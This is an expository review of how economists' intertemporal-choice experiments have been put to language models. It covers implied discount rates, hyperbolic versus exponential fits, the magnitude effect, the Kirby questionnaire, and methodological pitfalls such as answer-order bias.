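# Testing language models against the classic anomalies of intertemporal choice

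## What discounting theory predicts and how an anomaly is recognised

Intertemporal choice is the choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Saving for a pension and putting off a visit to the dentist are both examples. Economists and psychologists mostly study it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Their answers show how quickly a payment loses value for each person as the wait grows. The answers also depart from the standard theory, discounted utility, in ways so regular that they have names. Researchers have recently begun asking language models the same questions. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they produce text by predicting how a given text continues.

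### The question and its implied discount rate

Suppose the offer is $100 today or $120 in a year. The $100 is the smaller-sooner option and the $120 is the larger-later option. The implied discount rate is the annual rate ρ at which the chooser would be indifferent between them:

100 = 120 / (1 + ρ), so ρ = 0.20, or 20 percent a year.

For other delays the rate compounds. Indifference between $100 now and $110 in six months implies 1.10² − 1, or 21 percent a year.

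A single answer gives only a bound on this rate. Somebody who takes the $100 discounts at 20 percent or more, and somebody who waits discounts at 20 percent or less. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), describes two common ways to find the rate more precisely. In a choice task, the experimenter varies the amounts or the delay until the respondent's choice changes. In a matching task, the respondent fills in a blank, such as "$100 now is as good as $___ in a year." Matching gives an exact rate from one reply, but the replies are often crude. Many people asked what sum in n years equals $100 today answer $100 times n. The rate also depends on whether the question asks for the future sum or the present one. In a study by Shane Frederick and Daniel Read, the median respondent wanted $10,000 in thirty years to match $100 today, a rate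 of about 17 percent a year. When the question was what sum today would match $100 in thirty years, the median respondent said $50, a rate of about 2 percent a year.

The rate also reflects things other than patience, such as expected inflation and doubt that a promised payment will come. Anyone with a bank account could in principle ignore their own patience, take whichever option has the higher present value at the market interest rate, and then save or borrow to have the money when they want it. Frederick and colleagues suspect that, with adequate controls for these factors, many choices would imply much lower rates, possibly even zero. Tests for anomalies are somewhat less affected because they compare two rates, and a factor such as inflation raises both.

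### Discounted utility

The standard theory goes back to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In discrete time it values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on at

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

Here u(c) is the utility of what a person consumes in one period, and ρ is the discount rate. Each period of delay shrinks utility by the same factor, and the person adds up the discounted utilities. Samuelson used continuous time and wrote an integral of utility multiplied by e^(−πt), with π as the constant rate. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that his main aim was to measure utility, and that he used choices over time to do it. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral. Economists adopted the formula anyway, partly because it looks like compound interest, and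 partly because Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from axioms that seemed plausible on the surface.

The discount factor, 1/(1 + ρ)^k, depends only on the number of periods k, and this restriction matters for the anomalies. The same rate must apply to $10 and to $10,000. It must also apply to gains and losses, so a fine due next year is discounted in the same proportion as a prize due next year. The discount is also the same whether the question describes a one-year delay as "in 12 months" or gives the date on which the 12 months end.

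The model also assumes that u, the utility of a period, depends only on what happens in that period, so $3,000 a month feels the same after a year at $2,000 as after a year at $4,000. At any positive discount rate, it is then better to have the best first. Suppose every dollar is equally useful and the rate is 10 percent. Yearly payments of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, starting today, have a present value of about $5,298, compared with about $5,645 in the reverse order. Both Samuelson and Koopmans conceded that the assumption was unrealistic. Samuelson gave the example that how much wine a person drank yesterday affects how much milk he would give up for a glass of wine today.

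The discount rate ρ applies to utility, but the experimenter observes only dollars. If $200 brings less than twice the utility of $100, a person who is indifferent between $100 this year and $200 next year has a dollar discount rate of 100 percent but a lower rate for utility. Two unequal dollar rates are therefore evidence against the theory only under an assumption about how utility grows with money. Most experimenters assume that it grows linearly over the small sums they offer.

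### Constant and falling rates

The standard theory, exponential discounting, values a single payment A after a delay of D years at V = A/(1 + ρ)^D. In two alternative models, the discount rate falls with delay. One is hyperbolic discounting, V = A/(1 + kD), where k sets the steepness. James Mazur proposed this form in 1987. The other is the beta-delta model, which leaves an immediate payment at full value and values any later one at V = βδ^D × A, with β below 1. The factor β expresses present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate payments. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this model in 1968 to study altruism between generations. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* later used such preferences to explain why consumers might want to lock up their own savings.

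Answers like those Richard Thaler collected in 1981 motivated the rival theories. He asked what sum in one month, one year or ten years would be as good as $15 now. The median replies were $20, $50 and $100, which Frederick and colleagues convert to annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

When discount rates fall with delay, a choice can reverse if both options are postponed by the same amount of time, which cannot happen when the rate is constant. The table gives the present value of each option for the original offer and for the same offer postponed by a year. The calculations use ρ = k = 0.22, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, and treat utility as proportional to money.

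| Rule | $100 today | $120 in 1 year | $100 in 1 year | $120 in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100.00 | 98.36 | 81.97 | 80.62 |
| Hyperbolic | 100.00 | 98.36 | 81.97 | 83.33 |
| Beta-delta | 100.00 | 91.20 | 76.00 | 86.64 |

All three choosers take the $100 today. When both payments are delayed by a further year, the exponential chooser divides both values by 1.22, which cannot change their order. The hyperbolic chooser also divides the value of the $100 by 1.22, to $81.97, but the value of the $120 falls only from $98.36 to $83.33, so this chooser now prefers to wait. For the beta-delta chooser, β reduces only the value of the $120 when the $100 is immediate. Once neither payment is immediate, β reduces both values, and the chooser clearly prefers the $120.

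A hyperbolic chooser reverses on this pair only if k is between 0.20 and 0.25. Someone with a higher k takes the earlier sum both times, and someone with a lower k waits both times. The absence of a reversal on one pair is therefore weak evidence for a constant rate, and experimenters need many pairs. The shifted pair is still a cleaner test than Thaler's comparison, because the gap between the two options stays at one year. This matters because people may discount less per month over longer intervals, whenever those intervals begin. When Read measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month intervals within them, the three short intervals gave roughly equal rates, but the full 24 months gave a lower rate than the three compounded.

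### When a departure is an anomaly

In this literature, an anomaly is a regular departure from discounted utility, in which the same change in the question moves choices in the same direction across many people and amounts. *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1992) lists such departures by analogy with the better-known anomalies in choice under risk. Calling a pattern an anomaly does not imply that it is a mistake, and Frederick and colleagues note that people do not regard their own pattern as a mistake when it is pointed out to them.

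Falling discount rates are the best-documented anomaly. People also discount larger sums at a lower rate than smaller ones (the magnitude effect), and losses at a lower rate than gains of the same size (the sign effect). They discount less when the question gives a calendar date than when it gives the length of the wait (the date/delay effect). They prefer an improving series of outcomes to the same outcomes in reverse order (the improving-sequence effect).

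An experimenter tests for a magnitude, sign or date/delay effect by changing only that feature and comparing the two implied discount rates. Testing for the improving-sequence effect doesn't require estimating a rate, because discounted utility predicts the opposite choice at every positive discount rate.

### Putting the question to a language model

With a language model, the whole experiment is a text prompt that sets out two options and asks for one of them. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told models to choose exactly one option from a list, such as $25 in 7 days and $11 today, and to answer with only that option's text. They fixed the later sum at $25, $55 or $85, varied the sooner sum below it, and set delays from 7 to 180 days. Another set of their questions includes pairs with both payments in the future, which are needed to test for present bias.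 They measured the share of answers that picked the later sum. They also told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time, which is a nudge. Frederick and colleagues raise a similar concern about studies of people, that repeatedly asking them to choose between less now and more later already suggests that they ought to discount.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) infer a discount curve from the model's answers. They treat each option's value as its reward times a weight that depends on its delay, and assume that the model picks the option with the higher value. They leave open whether the hyperbolic form that fits people also fits models.

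An experimenter can also ask the model a list of questions and look for the point where its answer changes. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model chose between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The model took the earlier payment when it was 20, 19, 18 or 17 cents, and switched to the later one when it was 16. This implies a discount rate between about 18 and 25 percent for three weeks, which compounds to well over 1,000 percent a year. When all the questions are in one conversation, the first choice can influence the later ones, as it does in human studies. Using a separate prompt for each question avoids this because the model cannot see its earlier answers.

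Models usually generate text with some randomness, so researchers often ask the same question many times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, presented each pair of items in four wordings and in both orders, drew repeated samples of each version, and gave the options random labels. *Mind the Gap* (2026) instead removed nearly all the randomness, used five wordings, and in one setting added "equal" and "depends" to the permitted answers. An "equal" option would be useful in intertemporal choice, where the experimenter is trying to locate indifference.

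Researchers can also skip the written answer and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) records whichever of the letters A and B scores higher, and tests each case with the options in both orders. In the baseline conditions, the two orders gave conflicting answers in 19 to 27 of 32 cases, so testing both orders matters. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the option with the highest first-word probability is often not the one the model then writes, especially in models that follow instructions poorly.

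Reversing the order of the options and averaging the results can hide a model's bias toward one label. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, with the labels reversed in half the draws. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 draws, whichever side B stood for. Its average was therefore 50 percent for each side, the same as a perfectly balanced chooser's.

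This is a serious problem for discounting, because experimenters treat a 50 percent share as a sign of indifference. A model that always answers B, whichever option B labels, would look indifferent between $100 today and $120 in a year, and the experimenter would compute a rate of 20 percent. It would look just as indifferent between $100 and $150, which would give a rate of 50 percent. The rates would reflect only the amounts in the questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a case of this when they offered a small Qwen model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, under a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. The model chose the later payment about half the time, depending on position. Won and colleagues recommend publishing any averaged share together with how often the model gave the same letter after the options were swapped.

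The procedure also has to fit the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text and may not obey a request for a single letter, so researchers commonly score the probability it assigns to the full text of each option, adjusted for length. An instruction-tuned model has had further training, often with human feedback, to do what a user asks. A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The prompts in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) ask for only "A" or "B" when reasoning is off. When reasoning is on, they invite the model to take its time and finish with a marked answer.

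That difference can change the results. In tests by Won and colleagues, Opus gave the same letter under both orderings on 61 percent of dilemmas through the subscription client, 39 percent through the developer interface and 22 percent with reasoning switched on. If a reasoning model looks more consistent than its plain counterpart on a discounting task, part of the gap may arise because the plain model more often chooses an option by its letter rather than by the money.

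## Discount rates and discount curves measured in language models

A model can show a magnitude, sign or date/delay effect only if its answers yield a discount rate, and many models' answers do not.

### What makes a rate measurable

The implied discount rate comes from the sum at which a model switches to the later option, so the model must switch at some sum. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, state that with both dates and the sooner sum held fixed, the probability of choosing the later payment must rise with its size. Exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta discounters all meet this condition.

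Choices must also respond to delay in the right direction. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, give the example of a model that treats $1,000 in 20 years as worth $50 today, but $1,000 in 50 years as worth $100 today. The extra 30 years double the payment's present value, which implies a negative discount rate over those years.

Finally, the choice must stay the same when the order of the options is swapped. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a version of their question with no deadline, offering $20,000 in six months or $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later payment when it was listed second, but only 23 percent of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 96 percent of the time in one order and 92 percent in the other.

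Even a stable preference gives only a bound on the discount rate if the model makes the same choice at every sum offered. Anyone who takes $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months discounts at less than about 18.5 percent a year. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did so 97 percent of the time and always waited for the larger sums, so its rate could be anything below 18.5 percent. GPT-5.4 waited 62.5 percent of the time for $100,000 and always for $300,000. That would put its rate a little under 18.5 percent, although the 62.5 percent figure combines results from eight descriptions of the situation, one of which stresses long-term thinking.

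Small models still often fail to respond correctly to amounts and delays. Tak and colleagues fitted a surface relating the share of later choices to the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. The share should rise with the premium and fall with the delay, but it did not follow that pattern for most of their models, including several reasoning variants.

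### Choices that ignore the interest on offer

The clearest failure on amounts came from GPT-3.5, which was one of OpenAI's main models in 2023. Goli and Singh told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants paid in tokens. They offered 1,000 tokens in one month, or a larger number between one and 36 months after that. Neither payment was immediate, so present bias could not affect the choice. The larger number was

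1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12)

where d is the extra wait in months and i is an interest rate between 5 and 200 percent a year. One extra year of waiting therefore brought 1,050 tokens at the lowest rate and 3,000 at the highest.

The experimenters combined nine delays with seven interest rates to make 63 questions, which they asked in 22 languages. They collected 100 answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4, reversing the order of the options for half of the answers. The models sometimes replied that a language model has no preferences, so the experimenters edited the conversation to begin with the model agreeing to take part.

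GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22 percent of the time, and the share was about the same at 5 percent interest as at 200 percent. In a regression that held language and delay fixed, another 1,000 tokens changed the probability of waiting by 0.1 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model could compare amounts to some extent, since it took the larger payment 74 percent of the time when both arrived on the same date, and more often as the gap between them grew. Goli and Singh conclude that its preferences were lexicographic, meaning that amounts affected its choices only when the dates matched.

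A lexicographic rule has no discount rate, because the rate measures how much extra money makes up for a given wait, and under this rule no amount does. Someone who takes $100 today over $105 in a year has an annual discount rate of at least 5 percent. If they also turn down $300, the rate is at least 200 percent, and if they turn down $10,000, it is at least 9,900 percent. Someone following the rule refuses every offer, so larger offers keep raising the lower bound without ever setting an upper bound.

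GPT-3.5 did wait some of the time, but allowing for randomness in its answers does not produce a rate either. In the statistical model that Goli and Singh use, the odds of waiting work out as

P(later) / P(sooner) = [(1 + i) / (1 + ρ)]^(d/12μ)

where ρ is the discount rate and μ measures how random the choices are. For the odds to stay the same while i goes from 5 to 200 percent, μ must be enormous. But a very large μ pushes the odds towards even, unless ρ is enormous too. The formula can produce answers that ignore interest and mostly favour the sooner payment only if μ and ρ both grow without limit. Goli and Singh left GPT-3.5 out of their rate estimates.

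This may not be a real preference. When both amounts were due on the same date, GPT-3.5 still chose the smaller one a quarter of the time. Ross and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and two of Meta's LLaMA 2 models sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. Even extreme impatience would not explain that choice, because a heavily discounted payment is still worth more than nothing.

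### Rates for models that did respond

GPT-4 chose the later reward 16 percent of the time, even less often than GPT-3.5, but it did so more often when the interest was higher, so Goli and Singh could estimate a discount rate. They estimated it separately for two groups of languages. Languages such as German and Mandarin let speakers talk about the future in the present tense, and some studies have found that speakers of these languages save more. For this group, the 95 percent confidence interval was 172 to 195 percent a year. For languages such as English and French, which usually mark the future explicitly, it was 195 to 221 percent.

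Asking GPT-4 to explain its decision step by step lowered the intervals to 121–137 percent and 130–147 percent, which overlap. The ranking of individual languages also changed considerably with the model and the prompt, so the evidence for an effect of grammar is weak.

All the human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison found rates below 100 percent. But the narrow intervals around their GPT-4 estimates understate the uncertainty. Under their formula, a chooser waits half the time when the interest equals its discount rate. For a rate of about 200 percent, that point is at or above the highest interest they offered, so the estimate depends heavily on the formula. The unit of payment may also matter, since the estimate was 119 percent when they repeated the English version in US dollars.

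Ross and colleagues varied the sooner sum instead. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000. They posed each of the 217 combinations of delay and amount 100 times. They took as the present value of the delayed $1,000 the immediate sum at which a model chose each option half the time.

The researchers fitted a discount curve only to models that passed two competence tests. Present values had to fall as the delay grew, and the model had to prefer some money to none at every delay. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. All three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross, whose design the experiment followed. The fitted hyperbola accounted for 99 percent of the variation in GPT-4's present values and 97 percent in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57 percent in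 Gemini's, so Gemini's fitted discount rate, k, does not describe its choices well. Changing the order and labels of the options slightly shifted GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

More recent evidence of apparent impatience comes from a task without dated payments. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues told open-weight models to act as an unemployed worker who receives a benefit b and one job offer each day. Accepting a wage w means earning it every day from then on, which is worth w/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on tomorrow's income relative to today's. Refusing brings b today and another offer tomorrow. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts reveals its δ.

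Their conditions for a usable answer are stricter than those of the earlier studies. A single switching wage had to fit the model's answers better than a constant probability of acceptance. Acceptance had to be more common above the switch than below it, and errors had to be fewer than half of the answers on each side. Some models passed these checks but no δ fitted their answers, often because their switching wage was below the unemployment benefit. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer and had essentially no recoverable δ.

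Average values of δ mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. In the basic version of the task a period is one day, so a δ of 0.8 would halve the value of income in about three days. Ordinary estimates of human patience are far higher. However, the prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income, which requires no discounting beyond the stated daily chance of dying. The models may have underestimated the benefit of holding out for a better offer, in which case the low values reflect errors in calculation more than impatience.

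### The shape of the curve

Ross and colleagues fitted only a hyperbola, so their results cannot show whether it describes models better than an exponential curve. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues compared the two. They had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the multiple M at which the model was indifferent, and took 1/M as the fraction of its value that a payment keeps after that delay. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's results closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

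The main analysis excludes models that gave no consistent curve, so the trend with scale describes only the rest. The experiment also does not show that a hyperbola is the right alternative to an exponential curve. Every choice included an immediate payment, so an exponential curve would also fit a beta-delta chooser's choices badly. Mazeika and colleagues did not fit a beta-delta curve.

They also argue that hyperbolic discounting in larger models implies considerable weight on the future. This does not follow, because the shape of a discount curve does not determine how steep it is. With k = 2 per year, a hyperbolic chooser values $1,000 in five years at $91, while an exponential chooser with an annual rate of 10 percent values it at $621. They could have used their experiment to compare the steepness of the models' curves with people's, but they report no such comparison.

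Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, did compare models with people, and used the beta-delta model. They gave seven models questions from an international survey covering 53 countries. Two of the questions were matching tasks, which asked what sum X in one year, and what sum Y in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The two answers determine both parameters:

100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, so δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

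Erdem and Ashok report values of δ above 1 for four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and a median β of 1.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A δ above 1 would mean that a payment gains value as it moves further into the future, so the model would ask for less money after ten years than after one. They rightly say this makes no economic sense and take it as a sign of incoherent reasoning.

The δ values above 1 are hard to reconcile with the published medians. The models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten years. Even the pair that gives the highest δ, $110 and $150, yields only 0.97. The values above 1 may therefore come from a calculation error, and they are poor evidence about how the models discount.

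A β above 1, the reverse of present bias, is easier to interpret. It is rare in people, but sensible-looking answers can produce it. The median answers from the seven models were $105 for one year and $259 for ten. A single model that gave both would have a δ of 0.90 and a β of 1.05.

At 10 percent compound interest, $100 also grows to $259 in ten years. The prompt said that no calculation was needed, but the models seem to have done one anyway. If a model assumes 5 percent interest for one question and 10 percent for the other, β will come out above 1 regardless of how the model weighs the present.

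### The Kirby questionnaire

Psychologists often measure discounting with a standard set of 27 choices. It comes from *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), in which Kirby and colleagues compared 56 heroin users with 60 people of similar age. Each question offered a smaller reward immediately ($11 to $80) or a larger one ($25 to $85) after a delay of one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they chose on one randomly selected question. On average, the heroin users' discount rates were twice those of the controls.

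The questionnaire assumes hyperbolic discounting, with the delay D in days. Each item then has its own value of k, at which a person would be indifferent between the immediate sum V and the delayed sum A:

k = (A/V − 1) / D

A person with a discount rate k of 0.00016 would find $54 today and $55 in 117 days equally attractive, so only someone very patient would wait for the $55. The equivalent rate for $11 today or $30 in seven days is 0.25, so anyone who isn't very impatient would wait for the $30.

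A consistent respondent takes the immediate sum on every item up to some value of k and waits on every item above it. Suppose somebody chooses $67 today over $75 in 119 days (k = 0.0010), but chooses $85 in 91 days over $69 today (k = 0.0025). If the answers switch between these two neighbouring items, the person's k lies between the two values, and the scorer estimates it as their geometric mean, √(0.0010 × 0.0025), or about 0.0016.

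Most people's answers are not perfectly ordered, so the scorer chooses the k that agrees with the most answers. *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations* describes the full procedure. The 27 items form three groups of nine, with small, medium and large delayed rewards. The scorer finds k for each group and takes the geometric mean of the three. Many researchers also report a consistency score. *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity* explains that this score measures how well the fitted k predicts the respondent's answers.

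Another measure is the share of choices in which a person waits, which requires no assumption about the curve. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, this share had a correlation of −0.98 with the logarithm of k, so the two measures ranked the participants almost identically.

A language model can get a high consistency score without responding to the amounts or delays at all. If it answers "later" to all 27 items, its answers fit any k below the lowest value on the scale, so it scores as perfectly consistent and appears extremely patient. A model that always answers "now" also scores as perfectly consistent but appears extremely impatient. Experimenters therefore need to check that the answers change from item to item before interpreting k.

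### From less patient than people to more patient

The studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models were less patient than people. Erdem and Ashok found that models were more patient, with higher β and δ than people in almost all of the 53 countries. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that models were more patient than people on the Kirby questionnaire, but the same small Qwen models looked impatient when the experimenters varied the later sum to find the point where the models switched between the sooner and later sums.

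Much of this reversal comes from the human figures. The table converts the published rates into the sum in one year that would be valued the same as $100 today. The Kirby figures are extrapolated to one year from the fitted hyperbola, since the questionnaire's longest delay is about six months.

| Respondents | Source of the rate | Sum in one year that matches $100 today |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, paid in tokens | Goli and Singh | $272 to $321 |
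| GPT-4, paid in dollars | Goli and Singh | $219 |
| Seven models, 2024–2025 | Erdem and Ashok | $100 to $110 |
| Qwen3, Claude and Gemini models | Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Kirby questionnaire | $158 to $191 |
| People, studies in US dollars | cited by Goli and Singh | $104 to $130 |
| People, studies in Danish kroner | cited by Goli and Singh | $125 to $128 |
| Median of 53 countries and seven models | Erdem and Ashok | $200 |
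| Control group in the heroin study | Kirby questionnaire | $575 |

GPT-4 is much less patient than the people in the dollar studies, but its $219 is close to the median in the international survey, and it is far more patient than the control group in the heroin study. The models that took the Kirby questionnaire look patient only because the people who took it were so impatient, and they too would have seemed impatient next to the people in the dollar studies.

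The human figures differ so much partly because the studies used different sums and delays, and perhaps also because of inflation and doubts about payment. In one country in the international survey, the median respondent wanted $15,000 in a year to match $100 now.

A single model's estimated discount rate also depends on the procedure. GPT-4's rate fell by roughly a third when Goli and Singh asked it to explain its choices. The matching questions in *Artificial Finance* resemble textbook problems about compound interest, which probably lowered the models' rates further. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose on behalf of a user, which turns the question into one about financial advice.

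Researchers can detect a change in the models themselves only by putting the same questions to older and newer ones. Goli and Singh and Ross and colleagues both did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in both studies GPT-4 met basic conditions that GPT-3.5 failed. This is good evidence that GPT-4's choices were more coherent, but not that it was more patient. On Goli and Singh's questions, it chose the later reward less often than GPT-3.5 did. None of these comparisons with people put the same questions to models from both 2023 and 2026, so they cannot show whether models have become more patient over that time.

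## The magnitude effect, or greater patience for larger sums

Even when the wording of a question shifts a model's discount rate, an experimenter can compare the model's rates for small and large sums under the same wording.

### The effect in people

Richard Thaler's 1981 study supplied the standard figures. He asked people what sum in a year would be as good as a given sum now. As Frederick and colleagues report, they typically wanted $60 in place of $15, $350 in place of $250, and $4,000 in place of $3,000. The review converts these answers to continuously compounded rates with the formula

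r = ln(X/P) / t

where P is the sum now, X is the matching sum and t is the delay in years. For $15 and $60 the rate is ln 4, or 139 percent a year. Compounding once a year gives higher figures in the same order.

| Sum now | Matching sum in a year | Extra for waiting | Rate, compounded yearly | Rate, compounded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60 | $45 | 300% | 139% |
| $250 | $350 | $100 | 40% | 34% |
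| $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 33% | 29% |

People asked for more when the sum was larger, but not in proportion. If they had discounted $3,000 at the same rate as $15, they would have asked for $12,000. The rate falls mostly between $15 and $250.

Thaler's respondents also gave answers for other delays. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, lists medians of $30 in three months and $100 in three years in place of $15, which imply rates of 277 and 63 percent. So the longer wait lowered the rate, but even over three years the rate for $15 was about twice the one-year rate for $3,000. (In Thaler's other set of questions, the one-year median was $50.)

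Frederick and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found the magnitude effect. A more recent paper, *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, reports it for both gains and losses. The effect was weaker when the question emphasised the relative difference between the two sums.

The size of the magnitude effect is less certain. Andersen, Lau and Harrison found a statistically significant effect in data from a field experiment in Denmark, but it was much smaller than earlier studies had claimed. They could detect it only after controlling for unobserved differences between people. In one version of their analysis, the effect disappeared once the choices included pairs with both payments in the future. Most of the experiments that found large effects offered an immediate payment, so part of the effect may depend on offering payment immediately.

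The size of the effect also depends on whether the same person sees both sums. Shane Frederick and Daniel Read found a bigger gap between the discount rates for $10 and $1,000 when people judged the two in close succession than when they judged them separately. If models behave similarly, an experimenter who asks about small and large sums in one conversation will find a larger effect than one who starts a fresh prompt for each question.

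### Explanations

Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people respond to absolute differences between sums as well as to relative ones. The extra $1,000 on $3,000 feels like more than the extra $5 on $15, although both are a third. Formally, someone is indifferent between x now and y after a delay t when

v(x) = φ(t) × v(y)

where v is the value of money and φ(t) is the discount for the delay. If both sums are multiplied by c, the person stays indifferent only if the ratio v(cy)/v(cx) stays the same.

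That ratio stays the same for any power function, such as v(x) = x or v(x) = √x, so diminishing sensitivity to money is not enough to produce a magnitude effect. The elasticity of v, the percentage gain in value from 1 percent more money, has to rise with the sum. The ratio then grows with c, and a person who was indifferent between the two small sums prefers to wait when both are scaled up. On this account, the discount for delay is the same at every sum, and the whole effect comes from how people value money.

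A rival explanation is that waiting takes self-control, and people exert more of it when more is at stake. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* tested the idea with repeated magnetic pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region psychologists associate with self-control. Participants chose between an immediate reward and a larger one in two weeks or a month, 20 times with ordinary sums and 20 times with high ones. The study concludes that the magnitude effect depends on this region.

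Waiting may also have a fixed cost. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, give the example of cashing a cheque, which takes about the same trouble whatever the amount.

### Stating the interest rate

Read and colleagues tested the role of absolute differences by changing how the question described the later payment. In their model, a person waits if

W_D·D + W_R·R + W_I·I + W_F·F > W_T·T

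D is the difference between the two sums in dollars, R is that difference divided by the sooner sum, and I is the annual interest rate. F measures how much the offer looks like an investment, and T is the length of the wait. Each weight W is the attention the person gives to its feature.

Multiplying both sums by 100 multiplies D by 100 and leaves R, I and T unchanged. Anyone who gives some weight to D will therefore be more patient with the larger sums. A question that states the interest rate should draw attention away from D and shrink the effect.

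In one experiment, 219 people made hypothetical choices between taking a sum now, either $700 or $70,000, and investing it for one, three or ten years at 6, 12 or 24 percent interest. One group read the gain in dollars ("an additional $42"), another read the interest rate, and a third read both. The table gives the percentage of choices to wait.

| Wording | $700, 1 year | $70,000, 1 year | $700, 10 years | $70,000, 10 years |
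|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in dollars | 31 | 73 | 43 | 72 |
| Both | 44 | 68 | 42 | 61 |
| Interest rate | 56 | 70 | 41 | 52 |

Across all three delays, people waited more often for the large sum than for the smaller one. The gap was 35 percentage points when they read only the dollar gain, 13 when they read only the interest rate, and 23 when they read both. An experiment with 373 people gave a similar result, with a gap of 34 points for dollar amounts and 16 for interest rates.

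Over one year, stating the interest rate narrowed the gap by making people more patient with $700, and hardly affected their choices about $70,000. Over ten years, it narrowed the gap by making them less patient with $70,000. At 12 percent interest, $70,000 grows by about $147,000 in ten years, and people who read only "12%" probably did not realise it would grow that much.

The dollar figure seems to matter more than the idea of earning interest. Some respondents read that they would "earn $5,600" and others that they would "earn $5,600 in interest", and the two groups made almost the same choices.

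### The prediction for models

People rarely work out the interest rate in their heads, but a language model often can. Suppose a model calculates the rate from the two sums and waits only if it exceeds some threshold r*:

(y/x)^(1/t) − 1 > r*

Doubling both sums leaves their ratio, y/x, unchanged, so a model that decides by the rate alone gives the same answer at every size and shows no magnitude effect. A model that also gives some weight to the dollar difference would show a reduced effect, as people did when they read both figures.

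The prediction has limits. People who read the interest rate still showed an effect of 12 to 16 points, so knowing the rate does not stop someone from demanding a higher one on small sums. A model can also lack a magnitude effect without calculating anything, so a missing effect is informative only if the model's choices respond to the interest on offer. GPT-3.5 took the later payment about equally often at 5 and 200 percent interest, and it would probably have ignored a change in scale too.

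An experimenter also cannot assume that a model calculates the rate whenever it writes out its reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before choosing between $31 today and a larger sum in seven days. It turned down $85, citing possible inflation among other reasons, and then turned down $620, twenty times the immediate sum. Its explanations mostly repeated that money today is useful for immediate needs, though calculating the return would have made the answer obvious.

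### A magnitude effect in language models

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* provides the most direct evidence on models. It reports that models, like people, are more patient when the sums are larger. The models also showed a sign effect and a hidden-zero effect, which is greater patience when the question states that each option pays nothing at the other date.

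These models did not choose by the interest rate alone, because scaling the sums changed their choices. A language model has no prefrontal cortex and nothing to gain from an imaginary $100, so greater patience with large sums does not require self-control or a brain's reward system. Either could still cause the effect in people, since the same pattern can have different causes in people and models.

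Unlike people, the models discounted exponentially and showed no decimal effect, which is greater patience for sums with odd cents, such as $25.12, than for round ones. The preprint treats these differences as a sign that the models were not simply reproducing published findings.

Exponential discounting is compatible with a magnitude effect. A model could discount $100 at 40 percent a year and $10,000 at 20 percent, whatever the delay. Its choices would then be consistent with discounted utility across delays but not across sums. In the experiment by Read and colleagues, people who read both the dollar gain and the interest rate came close to this pattern. They were about equally patient at every delay but still 23 points more patient with the large sum. A model that works out the interest rate and also responds to the dollar difference might behave the same way, which would explain both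 results.

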